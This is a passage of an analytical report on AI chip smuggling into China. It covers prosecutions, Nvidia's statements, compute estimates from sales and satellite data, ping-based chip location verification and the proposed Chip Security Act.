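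These charges are all for fraud, money laundering and related offences, because Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. The court must decide whether the buyers lied to their suppliers, and it could convict them without establishing where the servers went. The case is therefore a better source on false end-user statements than on Chinese acquisitions. Deccan Chronicle's *Chinese National Linked To Nvidia Chip Network* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Li helped build a network supplying computing capacity to Chinese customers. That would be compatible with some servers staying in Southeast Asia while people in China used them remotely.

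Malaysian records might show what happened next. Police there have been investigating since April 2025 whether smugglers used the country as a transit hub or worked through local proxy companies. In The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026), the home minister calls the investigation "very complex" and reports no result. Malaysia began requiring permits for AI chips only in July 2025, after the period the Aperia charges cover.

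### What Nvidia knew

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. That month, Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for its records on Megaspeed. The published accounts do not show whether the request came before his statement, or whether he knew of it when he spoke.

On 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, describes how Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of having misled investors and the public with his earlier denials. Huang replied that he had not lied, and that he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips. He may well have been sincere both in his denials and in his testimony, since US prosecutors brought several large cases in between.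 But his claim of "no evidence" was already too strong in May 2025. Singapore had charged three men that February, and its minister had said publicly that servers probably containing Nvidia chips might have gone on from Malaysia to another country.

Jensen Huang says in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), that he believes Nvidia has not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them or would do so. Under US export rules, however, "knowledge" also includes wilful avoidance of the facts, so Nvidia could be telling the truth about its beliefs and still have a legal problem. There is no public sign so far that it has one, and according to Scribner, the Justice Department has said it has no evidence that Huang broke the law.

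Nvidia's vetting did work in one respect, because it led the company to stop selling to Megaspeed long before anyone brought charges. Jensen Huang told senators that Nvidia stopped after it inspected Megaspeed's data centres and got the impression that Megaspeed did not want it to look at some of the boxes. However, Nvidia stopped in June 2025, after the Commerce Department had been investigating for at least five months and had asked for Nvidia's records.

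Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026, days after the company's board began investigating whether foreign intelligence had targeted him. He has since returned to the post. He testified that he had never given Alice Huang sensitive information and had not believed she was a Chinese intelligence asset.

Nvidia has created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and its board has a new committee to oversee national security and export controls. The chief security officer will report directly to the chief executive. The company has also introduced Fleet Intelligence, software meant to help detect smuggled chips. The new staff may make suspicious customers easier to spot, but they will still depend partly on what server makers and distributors tell them about buyers, and the alleged smugglers in the Supermicro case included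 a senior executive of a server maker.

### What the cases have in common

In each of these cases, investigators suspect that an intermediary between the supplier and the real customer gave a false account of who would use the servers. Suppliers and shippers then copied that account into their own paperwork. An order, an invoice and an export declaration that all name the same end user may therefore not be independent evidence, since all three may repeat one statement by the buyer.

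The goods also crossed several borders, and each government saw only part of the journey. Singapore had the buyers' declarations, the US had the suppliers' records and Malaysia had whatever its customs officers recorded on arrival. An analyst who treated billing addresses as delivery addresses would also greatly overestimate how many chips Singapore had. According to AsiaOne, Singapore's then second minister for trade, Tan See Leng, told parliament in February 2025 that chips delivered to Singapore made up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, and that the rest of what Nvidia billed to companies there never entered the country.

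The alleged schemes also ran for a long time. The first Aperia charges came about 15 months after the earliest alleged lie. In a Florida case, the Justice Department charged four people over exports of Nvidia chips that allegedly ran from September 2023 until November 2025.

### Why cases cannot give a total

Smuggling cases cover only the schemes investigators find. If investigators find a share d of all diverted chips, and the cases add up to D chips, the true total is D/d. We can calculate D from the cases, but not d. For example, if D were the $510 million worth of chips in the Supermicro case, the true total would be about $1 billion if investigators find half of what is diverted, and about $10 billion if they find a twentieth.

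Even D is hard to add up. Megaspeed's reported $4.8 billion and the $2.5 billion in the Supermicro case may include some of the same servers, because prosecutors now say Shao bought through Supermicro's people on Megaspeed's behalf. Both figures also measure purchases, and some of those servers may have gone where the buyers said they would. The amounts are a minimum only if the allegations are true.

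The schemes that investigators catch may also differ from the ones they miss. Singapore's main case depended on an anonymous informant, and the American ones on suppliers, staff or records that US authorities could reach. Smugglers who bought second-hand chips for cash in a country whose police were not looking would be much less likely to appear in court records. The resellers and false end users in these cases may therefore be typical only of smuggling that leaves enough evidence for a prosecution. Similarly, a rise in the number of people charged could reflect more smuggling or more investigators.

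## Estimates of how much computing power each country holds

Court cases cannot show how many chips a country has in total, so researchers estimate how many chips the industry has made, then try to work out where they went. Many of the public figures come from Epoch AI, a research institute that publishes datasets on AI, and most of the other estimates below draw on its work.

Analysts usually measure computing power in H100-equivalents (H100e). They divide a chip's peak speed in 8-bit operations by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second. Nvidia's B200 comes to about 2.5 H100e and Huawei's Ascend 910C to about 0.76.

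H100 equivalents (H100e) are a poor measure of some chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a 2026 article in a newsletter on China and technology, estimates that Chinese buyers legally acquired about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips before the US restricted them in April 2025. These count as only 224,000 H100e because Nvidia had reduced the H20's calculating speed to meet US rules. But Nvidia kept the chip's memory fast, and ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 at running a finished model. National totals in H100e therefore reflect a country's capacity to train models better than its capacity to run them.

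### Counting chips at the factory

Chip companies seldom publish how many units they sell, so Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's and AMD's sales from the revenue in their earnings reports. According to the *Methodology* for its chip sales dataset, Epoch AI divides this revenue among chip types, then divides each share by the chip's average price. For example, if a company earned $30 billion from a chip with an average price of $30,000, it sold about a million of them. The price is the weak point in the estimate because large buyers negotiate it privately.

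The dataset aims to cover nearly the whole world stock of AI chips and includes the main ones from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and the Chinese designer Cambricon. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the cumulative world total at more than 15 million H100e, and the figure had reached 20 million by the time ChinaTalk made its estimate. The dataset leaves out several smaller Chinese designers, whose chips total roughly 160,000 H100e on ChinaTalk's figures. That is under 1 per cent of the world total but nearly a fifth of what ChinaTalk thinks China has made for itself.

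Huawei publishes less, so analysts estimate its output from the parts it can get. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), cite reports that TSMC made between 2 and 3 million processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) for Huawei. Each Ascend 910C needs two dies, and about 75 per cent survive packaging, so that would be enough for 750,000 to 1.125 million chips. Output is also limited by the supply of high-bandwidth memory, a scarce type that every AI chip needs. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much of it as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028.

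These methods are quite good at showing how many chips exist but much worse at showing where they are, because a sales figure records at most the first buyer.

### From a building to a chip count

Large AI data centres are hard to hide from satellites, mainly because their chips produce so much heat. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database lists three features that together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse: cooling equipment on or around the building, a row of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. Researchers find candidate sites through news reports, company announcements and other databases, then buy detailed satellite images. In the United States, they also look for permits. A company usually needs an air quality permit for its diesel generators, which lists their number and capacity.

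Cooling is the most useful of the three features, because nearly all the electricity that a chip uses becomes heat. From the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, Epoch AI has worked out how much heat a unit can remove given its type, its size and the number and diameter of its fans. The calculation then runs:

IT power = cooling per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for servers and networks)

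IT power is the electricity available to the computers themselves. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. The second overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and network equipment around each AI chip, and Epoch AI sets it at 1.74 for many servers. If each chip uses 1,000 watts, a building with 100 megawatts (MW) of IT power would therefore hold about 57,000 chips.

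An analyst who knows only the size of a site's grid connection first has to convert it to IT power. A site's total power is typically about 1.3 times its IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, so a 130 MW connection would support about 100 MW of IT power. That would suggest about 57,000 chips, if the owner uses the full connection.

Epoch AI has checked its model's estimate of cooling capacity at a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, against a permit. Images show seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model calculates 210.5 MW of cooling from the number and size of the fans. The permit lists the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute, or about 212 MW by the industry's standard conversions (three gallons per minute to a cooling ton, 4,396 watts to a ton).

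Few sites allow a clean test of Epoch AI's model. Where Epoch AI had another reference value, the model's estimates were between 77 and 118 per cent of it. Epoch AI had tuned the model partly on those values, so the true errors may be larger. It believes that 80 per cent of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the real figure. Mistaking one kind of cooling for another can cause larger errors. When researchers first analysed Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they mistook its air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

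### A worked example: Horinger

Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is probably one of the largest AI sites in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the site's chips as follows.

1. They bought images of the campus's three zones. The buildings are almost identical, but those in the north zone have few cooling towers, so they probably don't hold powerful AI chips. That left four buildings.
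2. From the cooling equipment, they estimated that the four could support 286 MW of IT power.
3. They looked for signs of use. Vapour hung over a cooling tower in one image, and in another some fans had coloured "ghosts", which appear when the blades are moving. Three buildings seemed to be running.
4. They allowed for empty racks. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* applies a reported occupancy rate of about 76 per cent for the area, which leaves 170 MW in the three running buildings.
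5. They inferred the chip type from what Huawei had been selling about four months before each building opened. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, or roughly 1,500 watts for each chip and its share of the other equipment.
6. They converted the chips to 81,000 H100e.

The 90 per cent range for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, so the top is nearly four times the bottom. The largest AI data centre in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times Horinger's central figure, and would still be larger if Horinger were at the top of its range.

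Step 5, identifying the chips, is the only one a satellite can't help with. Cottier and Bye find it plausible that Horinger holds 11 per cent of all the 910C chips Huawei had sold, but this is only a partial check because they used the same sales series to choose the chips. The choice of chip also greatly affects the estimate. Horinger gets about 480 H100e per megawatt, while the figures in Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* work out at about 840. If a Chinese operator filled a building with smuggled Nvidia chips and an analyst assumed they were Huawei's, the estimate would be far too low.

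Analysts can learn very little from the images about what the campus is used for. Moving fans show only that the machines are on. Huawei's documents describe the servers as designed mainly for training and running large models, and Cottier and Bye think the campus serves many kinds of customer. Analysts may not know who the tenant is either, because AI companies' deals with data centre owners are often secret.

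### How much of the world's stock the datasets cover

Epoch AI counted 96 sites with 15.1 gigawatts of IT power in the data-centre database in early December 2026. It estimates that these sites hold 46 per cent of the world's AI computing power, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79 per cent. The range is wide partly because the denominator, the number of chips sold, is also an estimate. Three months earlier, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* had estimated the share at 44 per cent, across 86 sites.

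Most of the sites in Epoch AI's database are in the United States, and coverage is probably worse elsewhere. Epoch AI accepts smaller sites abroad to compensate, but many countries publish no permits. The database leaves out most facilities that opened before 2024. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) says in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* that Epoch AI's published method does not detail how to analyse the satellite images, which makes the results harder for others to reproduce.

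A site's size matters most for a monitor. Epoch AI admits that it may miss many sites below 100 MW, which could add up to a significant amount. By the formula above, such a site could still hold tens of thousands of chips. The Shanghai company's 500 chips would draw less than one megawatt and could fit in a corner of an ordinary data centre. Some large buildings are also hard to assess. Amazon's standard design can house tens of thousands of chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside.

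In 2025, Pilz and colleagues studied about 500 AI supercomputers, mostly from public reports, and found about 75 per cent of their computing power in the United States and 15 per cent in China. They thought their list covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total, so those shares could be quite inaccurate if companies in some countries announce more than companies in others. Epoch AI still keeps a database of more than 500 such clusters, last updated in March 2026. Also in 2025, researchers at Oxford University looked at where the big cloud companies rent out AI chips, and found such locations in only about 30 countries. Their survey shows which countries have no public AI cloud of their own. But it counts locations rather than chips, so it can't show each country's share of the world's chips, and it leaves out private clusters such as Colossus 2.

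### Estimates of smuggling into China

Estimates based on sales figures or satellite images miss smuggled chips or count them in the wrong country. Three groups have tried to estimate the number of smuggled chips with Monte Carlo simulations. The analyst gives each unknown a range, and a computer picks a random value from each range and calculates the total, many thousands of times. This produces a spread of possible totals, whose accuracy depends on the ranges the analyst chose.

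Grunewald and Fist's median estimate is that smugglers took 140,000 chips into China in 2024. They modelled two routes. In the first, many small vendors sell chips that shell companies have bought abroad. News reports and their own searches suggested about 70 vendors, so they modelled 38 to 150, each selling 17 to 1,000 chips a month. The geometric midpoints of those ranges, about 75 vendors and 130 chips, give roughly 118,000 chips a year. Using the low end of both ranges gives under 8,000, and using the high end of both gives 1.8 million.

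On the second route, one to ten cloud companies act as fronts. Each orders 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and passes on 40 to 99 per cent of them. Grunewald and Fist gave a 75 per cent chance that only the first route mattered, 20 per cent that both did, and 5 per cent that their whole framework was wrong. The resulting 90 per cent range is about 17,000 to 772,000 chips.

They also searched three Chinese websites and found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for single cards. Among sellers who stated their stock, those selling servers had about 1,200 chips each and those selling cards had about 400. Applying those figures to all the listings gives a total of nearly 100,000 chips. But some listings may be fake, and the biggest deals probably never appear online, so the researchers treat the search mainly as evidence that the market exists.

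ChinaTalk took the CNAS figure for 2024 and added its own simulation for 2025, which had a median of 312,000 H100e. The Supermicro indictment had raised the simulation's median by 30 per cent, from 240,000.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) has the most detailed model. It estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Its median estimate in chips is 466,000, which is the most likely source of Tavenner's uncited figure of "over 450,000" chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025. ChinaTalk's total of 452,000 is closer to that figure, but it is in H100e rather than chips, and the researcher Tavenner interviewed credits Epoch AI and CNAS with the models.

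Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. Its resale estimate follows the CNAS vendor model and gives a median of 700,000 H100e. Its diversion estimate starts with alleged cases worth about 282,000 H100e and discounts them for false allegations and failed shipments. It then scales the result up to account for undetected smuggling, which gives 530,000 H100e. Epoch AI combined the two estimates by averaging their random draws, and acknowledges that this raises the median and narrows the range.

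Estimating the total number of smuggled chips from the number detected requires assuming a detection rate. If investigators find half of what is smuggled, 100,000 detected chips imply a total of 200,000, but if they find a tenth, the total is a million. Epoch AI's central assumption is 25 per cent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent), and it considers rates from 10 to 80 per cent. The analogy has some logic because catching a smuggler, like catching a fraudster, can expose years of earlier deals, but nobody has measured the rate for chips.

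Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, also account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100e on the list. The Megaspeed entry is based on the difference between the at least 136,000 chips that the company reportedly imported and the about 86,000 that Nvidia found at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI treated the two cases as separate in April 2026, before prosecutors linked them, so the list may count some of the chips twice.

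The three estimates broadly agree, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. ChinaTalk's and Epoch AI's models both reuse parts of the CNAS model, and all three draw on many of the same news reports. The evidence supports a total in the hundreds of thousands of chips but doesn't favor 450,000 over 250,000, so any single figure should be quoted with the range.

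### Located, owned or usable

"China's computing power" can mean the chips located in China, the chips that Chinese firms own anywhere, or all the chips that Chinese firms can use, including rented ones. The 500 chips in the Malaysian data centre count towards China's total when chips are counted by use, but towards Malaysia's when they are counted by location or, if the operator is Malaysian, by ownership.

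ChinaTalk's estimate, in H100e, separates the parts well enough to show the difference.

| Source of the chips | Median | 90 per cent range | In China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign firms | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Yes |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | Yes |
| Made by Chinese firms | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | Yes |
| Used remotely abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | No |

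China has about 1.8 million H100e within its borders, or 9 per cent of the world's 20 million, and uses about 2.8 million, or 14 per cent. The total under Chinese ownership probably lies between these figures, because the last row combines clusters that Chinese companies have built abroad with capacity they rent. ChinaTalk does not subtract chips that have burned out, so all three figures may be somewhat high.

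An official who wants to know whether export controls keep chips out of China needs the first total, while someone estimating how large a model a Chinese company could train needs the third. Adding up the third total across countries can count the same chips twice, since an American customer could rent next month the chips a Chinese company rents now. Analysts can also count a chip twice within one country. Megaspeed's missing chips, for example, belong in the smuggling row if they went to China, or in the last row if they are still in Southeast Asia serving Chinese customers. An analyst who builds the two rows from separate reports could easily include them in both.

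As a check, ChinaTalk also estimated China's computing power from the work its AI industry does, such as training models and answering users' requests, and again got about 2.8 million H100e. The two writers compared results only after both had finished. The match is mildly reassuring, but the second writer admits to much guesswork, and the first would be shocked if the figure were accurate to much better than a factor of ten.

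A later estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, is much higher. It puts the current total at 4.6 million H100e and expects 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report. Growth must explain some of the difference. But both estimates have Chinese firms using about 1 million H100e abroad, so for growth to explain all of it, the number of chips inside China would have had to double within months. Different assumptions seem at least as likely an explanation.

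The remote total is the least certain. ChinaTalk built it from known projects, the largest being a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves the American cloud company Oracle and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. It then applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered access. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives only a lower limit of 670,000 H100e and an upper limit of 9 million. The upper limit is roughly all the computing power that the main American cloud providers own and American AI labs do not rent, so it is the most that Chinese firms could use, not an estimate of what they do use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes a dataset of computing power by user rather than owner, but it covers leading AI developers, not whole countries. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their computing power serves companies based in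 China, and none would say.

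## Tests of methods for locating chips after export

Analysts can't be sure from sales figures and satellite images which chips are in a building. A regulator could learn more by sending a signal to each exported chip and timing the reply. The US Congress is close to requiring exporters to use this check or an alternative.

### Five kinds of check

In October 2026, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Tracking AI Chips*. The paper compares five kinds of methods for finding out where an exported chip is: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management software and geolocation. Geolocation can use satellite positioning (GPS), the networks a chip connects to, or the time a signal takes to travel between the chip and a trusted server (ping-based location verification).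 Feldgoise explained the results in an interview with Tavenner.

CSET's criteria were that a method should be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. This means that someone other than the chip's holder must be able to confirm the result, and the result must be precise enough to distinguish a permitted country from a forbidden one. The holder must not be able to fake the result easily, and the verifier must be able to repeat the check because chips move.

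Only physical inspection and ping-based verification met all four criteria. The other methods fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. Most are insecure because they rely on evidence that the holder supplies or can tamper with. A chip sent in by post shows that the holder had access to it, but not where it had been running. Inventory software runs on the holder's own machines. Avellar warns that a holder could stage a video inspection or use AI to generate the footage. GPS is more precise than timing but easier to falsify, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) that proposed timing signals to AI chips.

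CSET recommends that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets all four criteria, which for now means a choice of two.

### How timing a reply limits distance

Ping-based verification needs landmark servers, which are trusted computers at known locations. A landmark server sends the chip a message, and the chip answers. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond (ms), and the signal has to go there and back. If the reply arrives after t milliseconds, the chip's distance d from the server is therefore at most:

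d = (200 × t) ÷ 2 = 100t kilometres

If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply by fibre after 5 ms, the chip must be within 500 km, an area that includes Johor and Kuala Lumpur but no part of mainland China. Even Hainan, the island province in China's far south, is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 20 ms by fibre. Radio signals travel about 50% faster than light in fibre, so a cautious verifier might allow 150 km per millisecond of delay instead of 100. The 5 ms reply would then put the chip within 750 km, which still rules out China.

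Real replies take longer than the minimum because cables don't run straight, network equipment takes time to pass messages on, and the chip takes time to compute its answer. These delays make a chip seem farther away than it is. The holder can add more delay but can't make the chip seem nearer, because nothing can remove the travel time. A verifier can therefore send many pings and keep only the fastest reply. If 99 replies take 30 ms and one takes 5 ms, the chip was within 500 km of the server when it sent the fastest one.

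The test can rule out that a chip is in China, but it can't confirm that a chip is there. A reply that takes 30 ms could have come from anywhere within 3,000 km, which includes southern China as well as a badly connected data centre in Singapore itself. Using more landmark servers narrows the area, because the chip has to be within range of all of them.

The test is also harder to pass near the border of a country it is meant to rule out. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so ruling out China for a server in Hanoi would require a reply within a millisecond or two. Ordinary network delays could easily take up that much time.

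### How a chip proves its identity

A fast reply is useful only if it comes from the right chip. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, modern GPUs can prove their identity cryptographically. In a typical scheme, the server sends a new random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside the chip. The server then checks the signature against the public key on record for that chip. Because the number is unpredictable, nobody can prepare the answer in advance. If a machine in Malaysia forwarded the number to a chip in China, that would delay the reply by at least about 20 ms.

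Dummy servers like those in the alleged Supermicro scheme would fail this test, because a dummy has no key and can't sign anything.

Companies already use the identity feature commercially, and Transformer reports a successful demonstration for AI security on Nvidia's H100 chips. So the technique works on chips that exporters have shipped. But a demonstration doesn't show how well it would resist a smuggler with money and time.

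In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract the key used to identify it and use that key to make another machine pass for the chip. They propose identifying each chip by a hardware fingerprint instead, and their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy in small-scale tests. A working system would have to distinguish millions of chips, so even a very low error rate would produce many mistakes.

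Existing chips have the hardware to communicate with a landmark server. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that Nvidia would only have to issue an update to the firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip.

### The cost of each diverted chip found

CSET compared the two methods that met its criteria in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. For each scenario, it modelled each method's cost and how many diverted chips the method could be expected to detect. Tavenner reports that physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than the other method in any scenario.

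This result is stronger than one about the average scenario because it holds whichever scenario is closest to the truth. But it still depends on the model's structure, which all the scenarios share. For example, if the model overestimated how often smuggled chips fail a ping test, ping-based verification could look better than it should in all 10 million scenarios.

A rough calculation with other published figures supports the same conclusion. IAPS estimated that a ping system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) assumes that an extra BIS employee costs $240,000 a year. If an overseas BIS officer who does about 150 checks a year costs the same, each check costs about $1,600 before travel, and $1 million would pay for about 600 checks. One check can cover hundreds of chips in the same building,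 but it shows where they were on only one day, whereas a landmark server could test every connected chip weekly.

The comparison makes pings look slightly better than they are, because someone has to investigate the chips that fail the check. CSET wants to keep inspections for this follow-up. Feldgoise also says that location checks would make smuggling more expensive and deter some of it, but that nobody can know how much.

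### What a failed test means

A chip that isn't connected to the internet can't respond to a location check. Some owners keep their chips offline for good reasons, such as protecting sensitive data, and others switch them off for repairs or keep them in a warehouse. The verifier can't tell these chips from one that somebody has smuggled to China and disconnected.

False alarms could therefore greatly outnumber real cases. Suppose that smugglers have diverted a share f of all exported chips, that every diverted chip fails the test, and that a share a of the legitimate chips fail it too. The proportion of failures that are real diversions is then:

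f ÷ (f + a(1 − f))

If 1 per cent of chips have been diverted (f = 0.01) and 5 per cent of the others fail in a given week (a = 0.05), only about 17 per cent of the chips that fail have been diverted. For a million exported chips, that means 10,000 diverted chips among 59,500 failures.

Repeating the test would make a failure much stronger evidence of diversion. If legitimate failures were independent from one week to the next, only 0.25 per cent of legitimate chips would fail two weeks in a row, and about 80 per cent of all chips that did would have been diverted. The gain would be smaller in practice because network faults can last for weeks. Officials could also look at where failures occur, since a thousand chips at one address that stop responding on the same day are a much better reason to send an inspector than a thousand scattered failures.

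AI Frontiers also argues for an imperfect system, because an early sign of suspicious activity would let BIS act faster and target its enforcement better. Such a system would be more methodical than the current mix of tips and manual searches through shipping records. In the Megaspeed case, for example, a ping test could have shown which of the roughly 50,000 chips reportedly missing from the company's sites were still responding from Southeast Asia, though not what had happened to the rest.

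Older chips are also harder to locate this way. Some may lack the feature that proves their identity, and a smuggler who already has chips in China has no reason to install new firmware. A test introduced in 2027 would probably miss most of the chips already smuggled into China.

Even a perfect location test cannot establish who uses a chip or why. The 500 chips in the Malaysian data centre would pass because they are in Malaysia, while the Shanghai company kept using them. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the similar example of a chip in Singapore, which could be providing regional cloud services for an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. This gap is large, since Chinese firms get more computing power through remote access than from smuggled chips, according to ChinaTalk's estimates.

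The same article argues that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale. This is less convincing as an objection to pings, which require only an occasional fast reply from each chip.

### Trackers in shipments and Nvidia's software

US authorities have also put location trackers in selected shipments of advanced chips without the buyers' knowledge, according to a Reuters report relayed by Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (August 2025). They chose shipments that they thought were at high risk of diversion to China. The shipments included products made by Dell, Supermicro, Nvidia and AMD.

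A hidden tracker can help investigators prove where a particular shipment went, and the buyer doesn't have to cooperate. But it works only while it stays with the goods, and smugglers now know to look for it. It also provides no information about shipments that officials didn't suspect. Trackers are therefore best suited to building a case against people already under suspicion.

Nvidia's own system, Fleet Intelligence, works more like inventory software. The company announced it in December 2025 as a way for customers to monitor their chips' performance across several data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could also indicate which country the chips were in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026).

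On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, writes that the software can track processors for US government audits. The requirement covers companies like Megaspeed, and Nvidia can stop supplying a customer that refuses. The requirement should make it harder for a large customer to lose track of chips by accident, or to claim that it has. It is less clear whether the software would catch deliberate smuggling, because CSET judged that inventory software in general was not secure enough.

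### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would legally require checks of this kind. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, co-sponsored it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, as Huizenga announced in *Bipartisan Huizenga Legislation to Curb AI Chip Smuggling Passes Committee*. The chairman, Brian Mast, said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that exporters needed confidence that chips would not end up with the Chinese military.

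In June, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a revised version for the annual defence bill. Under this text, the Commerce Department would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI data-centre chips exported to, or moved within, foreign countries. The department could set different requirements for different regions and companies. It could choose from:

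- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company that continuously controls them or from another body the department considers reliable
- ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server
- any other method that can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chips.

So the law wouldn't necessarily lead to pings. The second option isn't among CSET's five kinds of method, and it looks a lot like the signed declarations BIS already collects. It could still work for a large American cloud provider that runs its own buildings and has much to lose from a false statement.

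In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects to the word "periodic" and wants inspections to be random or at very short notice, so that owners can't prepare for them. She has no legal training, but the problem is real, because the Act's text allows random visits but doesn't require them.

She also points out that the deadlines have slipped. The May 2025 version gave the department 180 days to require the first mechanisms, and the version that the committee passed gives it twice as long. The department would now have two years after the Act became law to complete its first assessment of stronger mechanisms, and up to two more years to require them. If it used all that time, the stronger mechanisms might not be compulsory until about the end of 2030.

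The June text is also weaker than the committee's in places. The committee's version would have made the final rule require companies to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip hasn't been diverted, while the June version says only that the rule "may" include this. The change is significant because BIS can do little about a failed test that nobody reports.

The department could also choose to keep a register of exported chips, with the location and current end user of each, and require companies to supply the information. This power could matter more to a monitor than the tests, because the register would identify who is using the chips at each location, which a ping can't do. In the case of the Malaysian data centre, though, its value would depend on whether "end user" meant the operator or the tenant. Rehman would make the register compulsory.

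The Congressional Budget Office expects BIS to need ten more employees to run the scheme, at a cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. This figure excludes what tracking would cost the industry. Companies have no right to an export licence, so the budget rules don't count new conditions for getting one as a cost imposed on them.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could do it, Newsroom America reports. His account is weak evidence by itself, because he has a stake in the bill, the representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine. The H100 demonstration and Fleet Intelligence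 make it more believable. The association's "untested" is easier to defend than its "potentially infeasible", at least for a system that has to cover millions of chips and withstand deliberate cheating.

By early December, the Act was close to becoming law. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding the Act and two other chip export bills to the defence bill. Politico judged his endorsement significant, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). According to Faisal, Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed. Congress had not yet passed the combined bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

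### Back doors and distrust

Critics of tracking worry that it would create a back door, a hidden way for outsiders to get into a chip or control it. They also fear a kill switch, which would let somebody turn the chip off remotely.

In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in its H20 chip, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, and its public position is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A year later, when lawmakers moved to add the three chip bills to the defence bill, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

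CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, claims in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill "explicitly forbids" such features. The bill's text is narrower. It says that nothing in the section should be read as directing the Commerce Department to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's capability or functionality, such as a kill switch or geofencing, or one that would meaningfully undermine the chip's cybersecurity. Geofencing limits what a chip does inside or outside set boundaries, as Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* explains.

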